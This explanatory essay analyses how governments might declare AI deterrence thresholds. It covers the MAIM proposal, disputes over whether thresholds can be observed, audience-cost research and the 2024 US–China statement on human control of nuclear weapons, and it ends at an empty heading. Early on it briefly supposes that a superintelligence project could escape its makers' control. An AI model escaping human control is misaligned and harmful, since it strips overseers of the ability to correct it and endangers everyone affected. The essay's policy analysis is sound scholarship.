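# How a government might first declare an AI deterrence threshold

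## What would count as a declared AI deterrence threshold

A government declares an AI deterrence threshold when it names a point in the development or use of artificial intelligence and says it will act against whoever crosses it. The idea applies the old practice of warning rivals about what will bring a response to a newer worry that one country might build AI powerful enough to dominate the rest. Since 2025, most of the detailed discussion has come from researchers and think tanks. A government could declare a threshold in a doctrine document, a leader's speech, a joint statement with a rival or a law, and could word it as a threat, a promise about its own conduct, or a ban that binds both sides. Many things resemble a declaration, and telling them apart from one requires some terms from the study of deterrence.

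### Deterrence and declaratory policy

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by making that action less attractive. *Refining MAIM*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organization in California) published as its author's own view, divides deterrence into three parts. The first is an unwanted action, such as an invasion. The second is a threshold, which the deterring state communicates clearly and which triggers its response. The third is a threat, which is a credible commitment to impose a consequence. Deterrence by denial makes the action more likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally that a neighbor might attack. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attacker worse off even if the action succeeds, which is how economic sanctions are supposed to work.

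Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use force or other coercion, which may be quite different from its secret plans. As an example, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, cite American generals who have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force, though nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be.

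Secret plans can also deter a rival who suspects they exist. But a public statement makes clear where the rival must stop, and the leader who makes it risks a loss of political support for backing down, which political scientists call an audience cost.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three men named their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

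The argument is that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on promises of peaceful use, and Hendrycks and Khoja remark that American assurances would not comfort Russia. The project might also escape its makers' control, which would endanger even their allies. Rival states therefore have strong reasons to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, laboratories with lax security, and a fragile chip supply chain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang held that the leading AI powers were already in this situation, and their recommendations aim to make it less chaotic.

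*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scheme in which one state's aggressive bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage. That description is broad, and the paper's clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development runs with full autonomy rather than with AI assisting people, as it does today. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human researchers in the loop. An appendix lists further capabilities of concern, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

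*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder of responses that starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the deterring state find out whether mild measures are enough. The paper calls on states to communicate this ladder clearly, so that neither side has to guess what would bring a harsher response. It also recommends talks to clarify thresholds over time, arrangements for inspection, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

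MAIM relies on the threat of preemption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. A government that declared a MAIM threshold would therefore have to explain why a rival's research on its own soil justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect that to change as national security officials grasp the stakes.

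### The dispute over where the threshold lies

According to MIRI's essay, the major problem with MAIM is that it lacks clear thresholds that states can monitor. Fully automated AI research is about the latest threshold a state could choose. The gap between acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, and a decisive weapon could be very small, and recursive self-improvement might finish before a foreign government had identified it. There may also be no single moment to react to, because each new model speeds up AI researchers somewhat more than the last. A state could therefore approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and it is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan.

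Moving the threshold earlier, to the abilities that would make automated research possible, has other problems. AI progress is general, so a model intended as the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to work out from a distance what the developers themselves do not know. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The essay calls this circular, because the threat only works if the deterring state can see the threshold, and it needs the inspections to see it.

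AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a publication that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to monitor but can mislead. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and sabotage what was in fact a national cloud computing program. It could also miss real progress that came from better algorithms, which satellites can do little to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

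Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They hold that MAIM does have a threshold, the intelligence recursion, and that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a similar judgment that at that pace China would probably notice American progress in time, though an unexpected jump in capabilities could catch it off guard.

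Their larger claim is that deterrence does not need precise thresholds, and that ambiguity can be an asset. They cite the American power grid, which no rival has brought down by cyberattack even though nobody has specified exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. Laws similarly rely on imprecise words like "reasonable". But a threat tied to an empty term such as "AGI" would, they say, shape nobody's expectations. They argue that states can start with a loose threshold and refine it through continuing talks. If talks fail, the rival will learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far.

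The grid example supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than they want it to. Washington would know about a blackout on American soil almost at once, even if it had been unclear about how large a blackout was too large. A recursion would happen inside a rival's data centers, where Washington might be unable to see it, and that is a different problem from being vague about severity. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for reasons other than fear of a nuclear reply. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about timing is stronger, but only if the projections they rely on are right, and salami slicing remains a problem even for a recursion that takes years.

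There is also disagreement about whether sabotage would achieve much. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those within its reach, according to MIRI's essay. In tabletop exercises its author had seen, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects to win world dominance may accept the delay, and the deterring state would have to threaten wider punishment to change its mind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend resources protecting its project, has a reason to choose less risky development methods, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

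The essay's remedy is to place the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to monitor. But this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the threshold would hold back harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

### Advice to the United States

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the matter from the US perspective. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. He considers what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed. He makes no forecast about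 AGI himself.

He recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He leaves the question of when to intervene to that exercise. He also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, diplomatic channels with both allies and China, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

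Press coverage in early September focused on the military options. Stokes lists diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and physical force, which includes strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system is finished. He rates such strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (passage translated by the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). He is less worried about cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (study quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that any strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and thought it extremely reckless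 to bomb data centers over what China might later do with them.

None of this is American policy. Stokes no longer works in government, and a think tank cannot commit the United States to anything. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) ("Utterly reckless: US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centers"), the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) condemned the study for poisoning the atmosphere, but told readers that a think tank report is not a decision of the US government.

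A government that wanted to turn the study into a declaration would find AGI an awkward basis for it. Stokes himself allows that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and Hendrycks and Khoja reject the term as too empty to deter anyone. A government can also plan for deterrence without a threshold on development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, describe AGI Rideout, a strategy in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares to counter the military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy is meant to deter conflict, and a government could adopt it without telling a rival to stop its research at any particular point.

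### A four-part test

Four conditions separate a declaration from advice, speculation and general warnings.

1. The speaker can commit the state. A president or prime minister can, and so can a legislature that passes a law or a ministry that issues official doctrine. A think tank or a retired official cannot. Serving generals are a harder case, because they may be reporting policy or giving their own opinion of it. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the generals in the cyberattack example above would need some backing from the White House before their remarks counted.
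2. The statement names an AI activity. Automated AI research would do, and so would training a model above a given amount of computing power or letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. A vow never to let a rival dominate the world names a fear and leaves the rival to guess which activity would trigger a response.
3. The line is one that somebody could in principle observe, whether by satellite, inspection, espionage or the effects of crossing it. The government need not have the means to do so today. On this reading an intelligence recursion passes, though narrowly, and "AGI" with no further definition fails.
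4. The statement includes a response. It can leave the means open, as a promise to stop the project by whatever means prove necessary would do. An expression of grave concern does not count, because it commits the speaker to nothing.

The bar for declaring a threshold is deliberately lower here than for successful deterrence. MIRI's checklist for success has seven conditions, including a credible ability and will to carry out the threat, harm that outweighs what the rival stands to gain, and a rival that responds to incentives. A government that declared a threshold nobody believed would still have declared one, and historians would date the practice from that day.

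A declaration in the strict sense meets all four conditions, so it names both a line and a response to crossing it. The broad sense does not require the response, which is the fourth condition. The distinction matters because governments find it much easier to say what should not happen than to say what they will do if it does.

Declarations also differ in whom they restrain. The sentences below are inventions, all about the same activity, so that only the framing changes.

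- A threat is a declaration that the speaker will respond if another state crosses the line: "If any country allows AI systems to design their successors without human approval, we will disable the data centers that do it."
- A restraint pledge is a declaration that the speaker itself will not cross the line: "We will not allow AI systems to design their successors without human approval."
- A shared prohibition is a declaration by two or more states that none of them may cross the line: "Our two countries agree that neither will allow AI systems to design their successors without human approval."

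The threat meets the strict test as it stands, while the shared prohibition and the restraint pledge meet only the broad one. A shared prohibition meets the strict test once the parties add what they will do to a violator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed something of that kind in *Time* magazine in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A restraint pledge is harder to convert because it binds only the government that makes it, and governments rarely announce penalties for breaking their own pledges.

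As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a government declaration that meets the strict test. MAIM includes a line and a ladder of responses, but it is not an official statement by any government, and neither is Stokes's study. The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons came from officials with the authority to commit their countries and concerned a specific use of AI, but it specified no response, so it could count only in the broad sense.

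## How the form of a statement affects what it commits a government to

A government could put the same sentence about automated AI research in a ministry's doctrine, a president's speech, a joint statement with a rival, or a law. A rival would have reason to take some of these more seriously than others, because they differ in how many people had to agree to the words and in what consequences the government would face for ignoring them later.

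### Drafting, consent and withdrawal

The comparison below reflects usual practice, mostly in the United States, and there are exceptions to nearly every entry.

| | Doctrine document | Speech | Joint statement | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts and clears it | Ministry staff draft it; other agencies and the leader's office review it | Speechwriters and security advisers draft it; the leader can depart from the text | Diplomats from each side negotiate a single text; each capital approves it | Legislators or ministries draft it; committees amend it |
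| How fast it can appear | Months, sometimes more than a year | Hours | Days if talks are well advanced, otherwise months or years | Usually months or years; days in an emergency |
| How exact its wording tends to be | Careful, with deliberate gaps | Varies widely; loosest when the leader improvises | Short and general, because each side strikes out what it cannot accept | Exact in its definitions, often with discretion for the executive |
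| Who must consent | The minister, and in practice the head of government | The speaker alone | Every government that signs | The legislature, plus the president unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto |
| How the government withdraws it | It issues a new edition, or the leader contradicts the old one | Aides "clarify" it, or the leader stops repeating it | Any party disavows it or stops observing it | The legislature repeals it, amends it or lets it expire |

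A president can announce a threshold on the day worrying intelligence arrives, before the Pentagon has worked out how to enforce it. A president can also improvise one, as Barack Obama did in 2012 when a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons. Drafting a doctrine document gives military planners and lawyers time to object, which makes a careless threshold less likely but also gives each agency a chance to weaken the wording.

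A joint statement needs the consent of the government it would restrain, so it suits a shared prohibition much better than a threat. Beijing would be very unlikely to sign a text in which Washington promised to sabotage Chinese data centers.

How firmly a law commits a government depends a good deal on whether it authorizes action or requires it. A statute that authorizes the president to disrupt a foreign AI project leaves the decision to the president, who can decline to act without breaking a promise. A statute that requires a response is a stronger commitment, although Congress often lets the president waive such requirements. In China, the Communist Party's leadership directs both the ministries and the legislature, so a Chinese law would add less independent consent than an American one.

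Laws are hard to repeal, which usually helps deterrence because a rival can expect the threat to last. But an AI threshold set at a certain amount of computing power goes out of date as developers learn to get more from each chip, and a legislature may take years to change it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Once a rival has crossed a line, a government may be worse off carrying out its threat than letting the matter go. A rival who sees this in advance will ignore the warning. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the standard solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who took up the problem in the 1950s, when the United States had acquired security commitments around the world and needed others to believe it would fight for them. Schelling, drawing on the new field of game theory, argued that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands,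 so that backing down becomes impossible or very damaging to itself.

His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, provided the other driver sees it happen and can still steer.

Governments rarely have anything so final to throw away. The political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders can use their own public instead, by making a threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this from another way of convincing a rival:

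- A leader ties hands by creating audience costs, which fall due later and only if the leader fails to follow through.
- A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, so it does not in itself make backing down any worse. It works as a signal because a government that cared little about the issue would not have spent it.

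In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that the risk arises because a public threat, which can reveal that a leader was already willing to fight, can also lock in a leader who was not. If both sides lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they may fight over something that neither thought worth a war.

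A declared AI threshold mostly ties a government's hands, since issuing a statement takes little money or effort. A government would sink costs by paying for satellites and analysts to watch foreign data centers, or by building a cyber unit able to disable them. Besides sending a signal, having the cyber unit ready would make a later response easier. A law, unlike a speech, could both declare the threshold and fund its enforcement.

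### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a government has declared that it will sabotage any foreign project that fully automates AI research. Responding would cost it 10, counting retaliation and the risk of war, and tolerating a real crossing would cost it 7. Backing down would cost a further 2 if it had made the declaration in a speech, or 5 if it had passed a law. The threat is credible only if standing by would cost more than responding:

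- With no declaration, standing by costs 7, which is less than 10.
- After a speech, it costs 7 + 2 = 9, which is still less than 10.
- After a law, it costs 7 + 5 = 12, which is more than 10.

Only the law makes the threat credible. The speech makes backing down worse for the government, but not by enough to close the gap of 3.

Now suppose that the apparent crossing may be a misreading, with probability *q*. A false alarm does the government no harm if it stands by, so the expected cost of tolerating the crossing falls from 7 to 7(1 − *q*). Assume that the audience cost is due either way, because the public has heard that the rival crossed the line and sees its own government do nothing. The law's threat now holds only if

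7(1 − *q*) + 5 > 10

which requires *q* to be below 2/7, or about 29%. If the government puts the chance of a misreading at 20%, standing by costs 5.6 + 5 = 10.6, so it responds, and one in five such responses would hit a rival that had crossed nothing. Once the chance reaches 2/7, the threat fails. A rival therefore does not need to hide its project completely. It only needs to leave that much doubt, which is not hard when AI progress is so difficult to observe from abroad.

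A larger audience cost would keep the threat credible under more doubt. With an audience cost of 8, the threat would remain credible until *q* reached 5/7, or about 71%. But the government would then attack even when the evidence was more likely wrong than right. With an audience cost above 10, it would attack even when it knew the alarm was false, because backing down would hurt it more at home than attacking would hurt it abroad.

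The public may punish restraint after a false alarm less than assumed here. Snyder and Borghard mention that the Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realizing that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. They also cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. If the public forgave restraint whenever the crossing proved false, the law's condition would become 12(1 − *q*) > 10, and the threat would fail once *q* reached 1/6, or about 17%. Such forgiveness would make a mistaken attack less likely but the threat easier to defeat by concealment.

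### Survey experiments on audience costs

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist, using experiments in American opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbor. The experiments randomly varied whether the attacker was a dictatorship or a democracy, why it attacked, how strong its military was, and whether its victory would hurt American interests. Some respondents then read that the president had stayed out. Others read that the president had threatened to intervene but backed down after a verbal threat, a show of force or actual combat. All respondents rated how the president handled the situation.

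An empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points compared with staying out from the start. The penalty appeared under many conditions and grew with the level of escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence, much as the theory predicts.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that party loyalty did not protect Donald Trump from audience costs during the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on him for an empty threat. He could reduce them by explaining that backing down was in America's interest.

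It is less obvious that audience costs should exist in China, where voters cannot remove the leadership. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, repeated Tomz's design there with 3,261 adults in two waves in 2014, replacing the president with the Chinese government. Disapproval was 12 points higher after an empty verbal threat than after staying out, fairly close to the American figure. However, the increase was 5.6 points in the first wave and 14 in the second, and the researchers changed how they asked about approval between waves. Their respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. Many said they would express disapproval through social media and other channels, and Li and Chen suggest the government would take this seriously because online anger can lead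 to street protests.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, as audience cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval of restraint also rose when the government justified it by invoking future success. A Chinese leader may therefore gain at home from a vague warning about American AI without having to act on it, which gives Washington a reason to discount such a warning.

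None of these experiments measures the full comparison in the worked example. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that Tomz showed that a president loses support by backing down, but did not compare this with the support lost by going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples to measure presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. The experiments vary how far a leader escalates but do not compare a speech with a law or a doctrine document, so the higher audience cost for a law remains a plausible assumption. They also concern invasions and territorial disputes, which most people understand more readily than a foreign AI research program.

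### The objection that leaders avoid committing themselves

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

1. Leaders think it imprudent to commit themselves unambiguously, and nearly always keep some flexibility.
2. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader's deeds match the leader's words.
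3. The public cares about national honor whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.
4. Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not reason about a democratic leader's domestic troubles in the way the theory requires.

Some of the evidence that leaders are cautious comes from a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders typically left some doubt about what would trigger a response and when, where and how it would come. When they issued a clear ultimatum, they almost always intended to fight anyway, and some wanted an excuse to attack.

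Vague wording also makes it easier to avoid carrying out a threat. A leader can argue that the rival's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a concession elsewhere had made a response unnecessary, or that a token gesture had already fulfilled the threat. A government that had drawn a line at "dangerous" AI research, for example, could decide that a rival's project was not dangerous after all, or impose a minor export restriction and call that the response.

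Even when a government seems to have tied its own hands in a crisis, its firmness often has another explanation. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda, on the Nile, and the British government published its hard-line diplomatic correspondence, which observers thought committed it to its position. But the British public had been demanding strong action since it learned of the French advance, and cabinet hard-liners were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard conclude that these preferences explain the commitment, so audience costs add little to the explanation. They regard the Suez crisis of 1956 as the clearest case of an ultimatum, and conclude that the threatening side's public did not punish it for backing down.

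Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs rarely appear in the historical record because leaders who fear punishment for an empty threat avoid making one. Snyder and Borghard accept that this selection effect is real but think the reply goes too far. The theory depends on leaders running some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so the record should show at least some of them being punished.

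Defenders can also cite Tomz's experiments, which found substantial audience costs even after taking respondents' policy views into account. Snyder and Borghard answer that a survey shows respondents the broken threat directly, which real news coverage may not do. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, offers some support for the theory's wider claim that public opinion matters in crises. He argues that vivid public anger in an authoritarian state draws foreign attention to its threats, while the state's visible management of that anger reassures the target that the threat is conditional. This mechanism is different from voters punishing a bluff.

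Snyder and Borghard make the stronger case about past crises, but their evidence does not fully apply to AI thresholds. Like most of this literature, their study covers only threats that leaders make during a crisis, whereas a declared AI threshold would normally be a public commitment made well in advance. A leader might find it easier to make such a commitment when a crossing seems years away, and a successor in office when the crossing happens might find it easier to disown. The public may also have no strong opinion about automated AI research before the crisis, and Snyder and Borghard found audience costs only where the public already favored a hard line.

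A rival has another reason to take a law seriously, even if audience costs are small. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz found that democratic leaders are reluctant to make irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy. A law passed with votes from both parties would show a rival that the country was united behind the threshold and that the threshold would probably outlast the next election.

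### Ambiguity and precision

The case for a vague threshold rests largely on what the government does not yet know. Snyder and Borghard explain that governments make threats in a crisis both to gain leverage and to find out how much risk the other side will run. Clear wording helps with leverage, but vague wording lets a government learn more before it commits itself, and they argue that wars would be far more frequent if leaders locked themselves in first. An explicit military threat can also make the dispute a matter of honor for the rival, so that the rival too finds it harder to back down.

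A precise line also shows a rival what it can get away with. If a government threatens to act against any training run above a stated amount of computing power, the rival can reasonably infer that the government will tolerate a slightly smaller one. The rival can also divide the work so that no single run crosses the line.

The first argument for a precise threat is that a rival needs to know where to stop. Precision also helps create audience costs, to the extent they exist, because the public cannot accuse a leader of breaking a promise whose meaning is unclear. Survey respondents tend to judge precise threats more credible than vague ones. If a rival can foresee the loopholes in an ambiguous threat, the threat loses much of its bargaining value before anyone uses those loopholes.

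The form of an AI threshold also affects the risk of misreadings. A threshold based on something inspectors can count, such as chips in a data center, should lower *q* in the worked example and so make the threat more credible without raising the audience cost. An exact definition of full automation would not do this, because outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a rival had met it.

Much of this disagreement eases if the government treats the line and the response separately. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left the response open. A government could combine an open response with an exact line, so the rival would know where to stop but not what would happen if it continued. Vagueness about the line is more damaging when the evidence is already doubtful, because the rival can deny that its project counts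 and the threatening government can accept the denial when it would rather not act. A doctrine document suits this combination because its drafters have time to define the line and can keep their enforcement plans secret. A leader's speech seldom has room for the definition, but it can refer to one that a ministry has already published.

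## The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office. According to the White House readout (2024), both presidents affirmed that people must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments had not made such a statement before. They did not sign a joint text, so the statement exists only in the separate readouts that each government wrote of the meeting.

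Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces both accounts in full. Their sentences on human control are nearly identical, except that in China's English text the presidents "stressed" the need for it instead of affirming it. The White House reported that the leaders also saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese readout omitted both points, but a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson included them the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The spokesperson also listed human control among the meeting's "common understandings", this time using the verb "affirmed".

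The sentence on human control does not mention AI, and on its own it could be about accidental launches or a rogue commander. It concerns AI only because both governments put it in a paragraph about AI.

Xi used his firmest language at the meeting on other subjects. He named four "red lines" for China that, according to the Chinese readout, "must not be challenged": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development.

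Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the sentence to reporters that day in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He called it "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk, and a foundation for working with China on nuclear risk. He worried about the longer term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field, though he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. "You need to start somewhere," he said. Asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, he said the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

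### How the commitment reached Lima

In early 2021, nearly four years before the statement, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission, an American advisory body that Eric Schmidt chaired before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also wanted Washington to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and China. This history comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a fact sheet on what each nuclear-armed state has promised.

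In June 2022, Britain became the first nuclear power to pledge publicly that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI. It made the pledge in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, where it also encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same.

On July 29, 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, which they described as long-standing policy. They made this pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons. The pledge is one of nine items in a list of ways to reduce nuclear risk, and the paper does not mention AI. Russia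 had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the paper begins by condemning its "reckless nuclear actions", so the three governments probably also wanted to contrast their own conduct with Russia's.

The United States put the commitment into its own doctrine in October 2022. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of American nuclear policy, the U.S. Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a passage on preventing accidental and unauthorized launches.

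In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States, France and Britain had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of nuclear weapons, and that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in The News. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to work on AI risk, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The talks produced no joint text, and it is unclear whether the delegations discussed nuclear launch decisions.

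In September 2024 a conference on military AI in South Korea adopted a Blueprint for Action that repeated the three-power wording almost exactly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later, a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed in Beijing, and he said that was a question for the Chinese.

The United States first stated the principle jointly with allies, then in a doctrine document three months later. China joined the United States in affirming it two years and three and a half months after the joint statement with allies, and about six months after Dean's public request. Congress also wrote a version of the principle into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025.

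The commitment became narrower when China joined. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data, reports an attack that is not happening and recommends retaliation. A president with a few minutes to decide approves the strike. This does not violate the Lima sentence, because a human made the decision. The three-power wording is stricter. It would also require human involvement in interpreting the satellite data, because that is an action critical to informing the decision. The scenario is plausible. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) warns that an AI recommendation can seem more objective than a human assessment, and that officers under pressure may rely on it too much.

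### The statement under the four-part test

Biden and Xi could both commit their states, although Biden had little time left in office. The statement also names an AI activity, letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, if the sentence is read together with the rest of its paragraph. This limits how a government uses AI but not how capable its AI may become.

It is harder to judge whether anyone could observe a crossing, because neither readout defines "human control". Since 2012 the Pentagon has distinguished between a human "in the loop", who must authorize an attack before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop one. If China built a system that would launch unless an officer intervened, Washington could call it a breach while Beijing called it human control. A system that launched with no human involvement would be a breach on any definition, and an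 inspector or a well-placed spy could in principle discover it. The statement therefore narrowly passes this part of the test. However, it provides for no inspections, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that governments deliberately isolate nuclear command systems and keep them opaque, which would make any AI inside them difficult to check.

The statement fails the last part of the test because it includes no response to a breach. American officials have stated such responses in other policies. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the U.S. Department of Defense warned that a North Korean nuclear attack "will result in the end of that regime".

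A response to a breach of the Lima statement would have been very hard to devise. If Washington learned that China had automated its launch decisions and sabotaged the system, Beijing could mistake the sabotage for the start of a nuclear attack. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns of a related danger, that a state might mistake a cyberattack on its conventional command systems for a threat to its nuclear arsenal if the two are connected. Threatening to enforce the Lima statement might therefore have increased the risk of the accidental war the statement was meant to help prevent.

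The Lima statement was a declaration only in the broad sense. Its framing is closest to a shared prohibition, but a weak one, because Biden and Xi affirmed a need to maintain human control, whereas the United States, Britain and France wrote in 2022 that they "will maintain" it.

### Why it was easy to agree

Neither side gave up anything it wanted. The United States had publicly made the same promise in stronger words two years earlier. Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, had no obvious reason to want a machine to decide for him whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to dismantle a system, admit inspectors or stop using AI to detect attacks and plan strikes.

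A limit on AI development would have been far harder to agree on than human control of nuclear weapons. Xi named China's right to development as one of four "red lines" that day, and in the same meeting he complained about American export controls on advanced chips, which limit how much computing power China can buy. Sullivan confirmed that Biden had defended the controls in reply.

The agreement took more than two years, which is odd given how little either side had to concede. Sullivan would say only that the two governments had not reached it at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, and now had. Beijing may have cared more about the source of the pledge than its content. To join in 2022, China would have had to endorse a text in which three Western powers condemned Russia, whereas in Lima it could issue the words as its own, from a meeting between equals. The delay suggests that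 even a pledge requiring almost no practical concession may need the right occasion before a rival will accept it.

### A first step or a cheap promise

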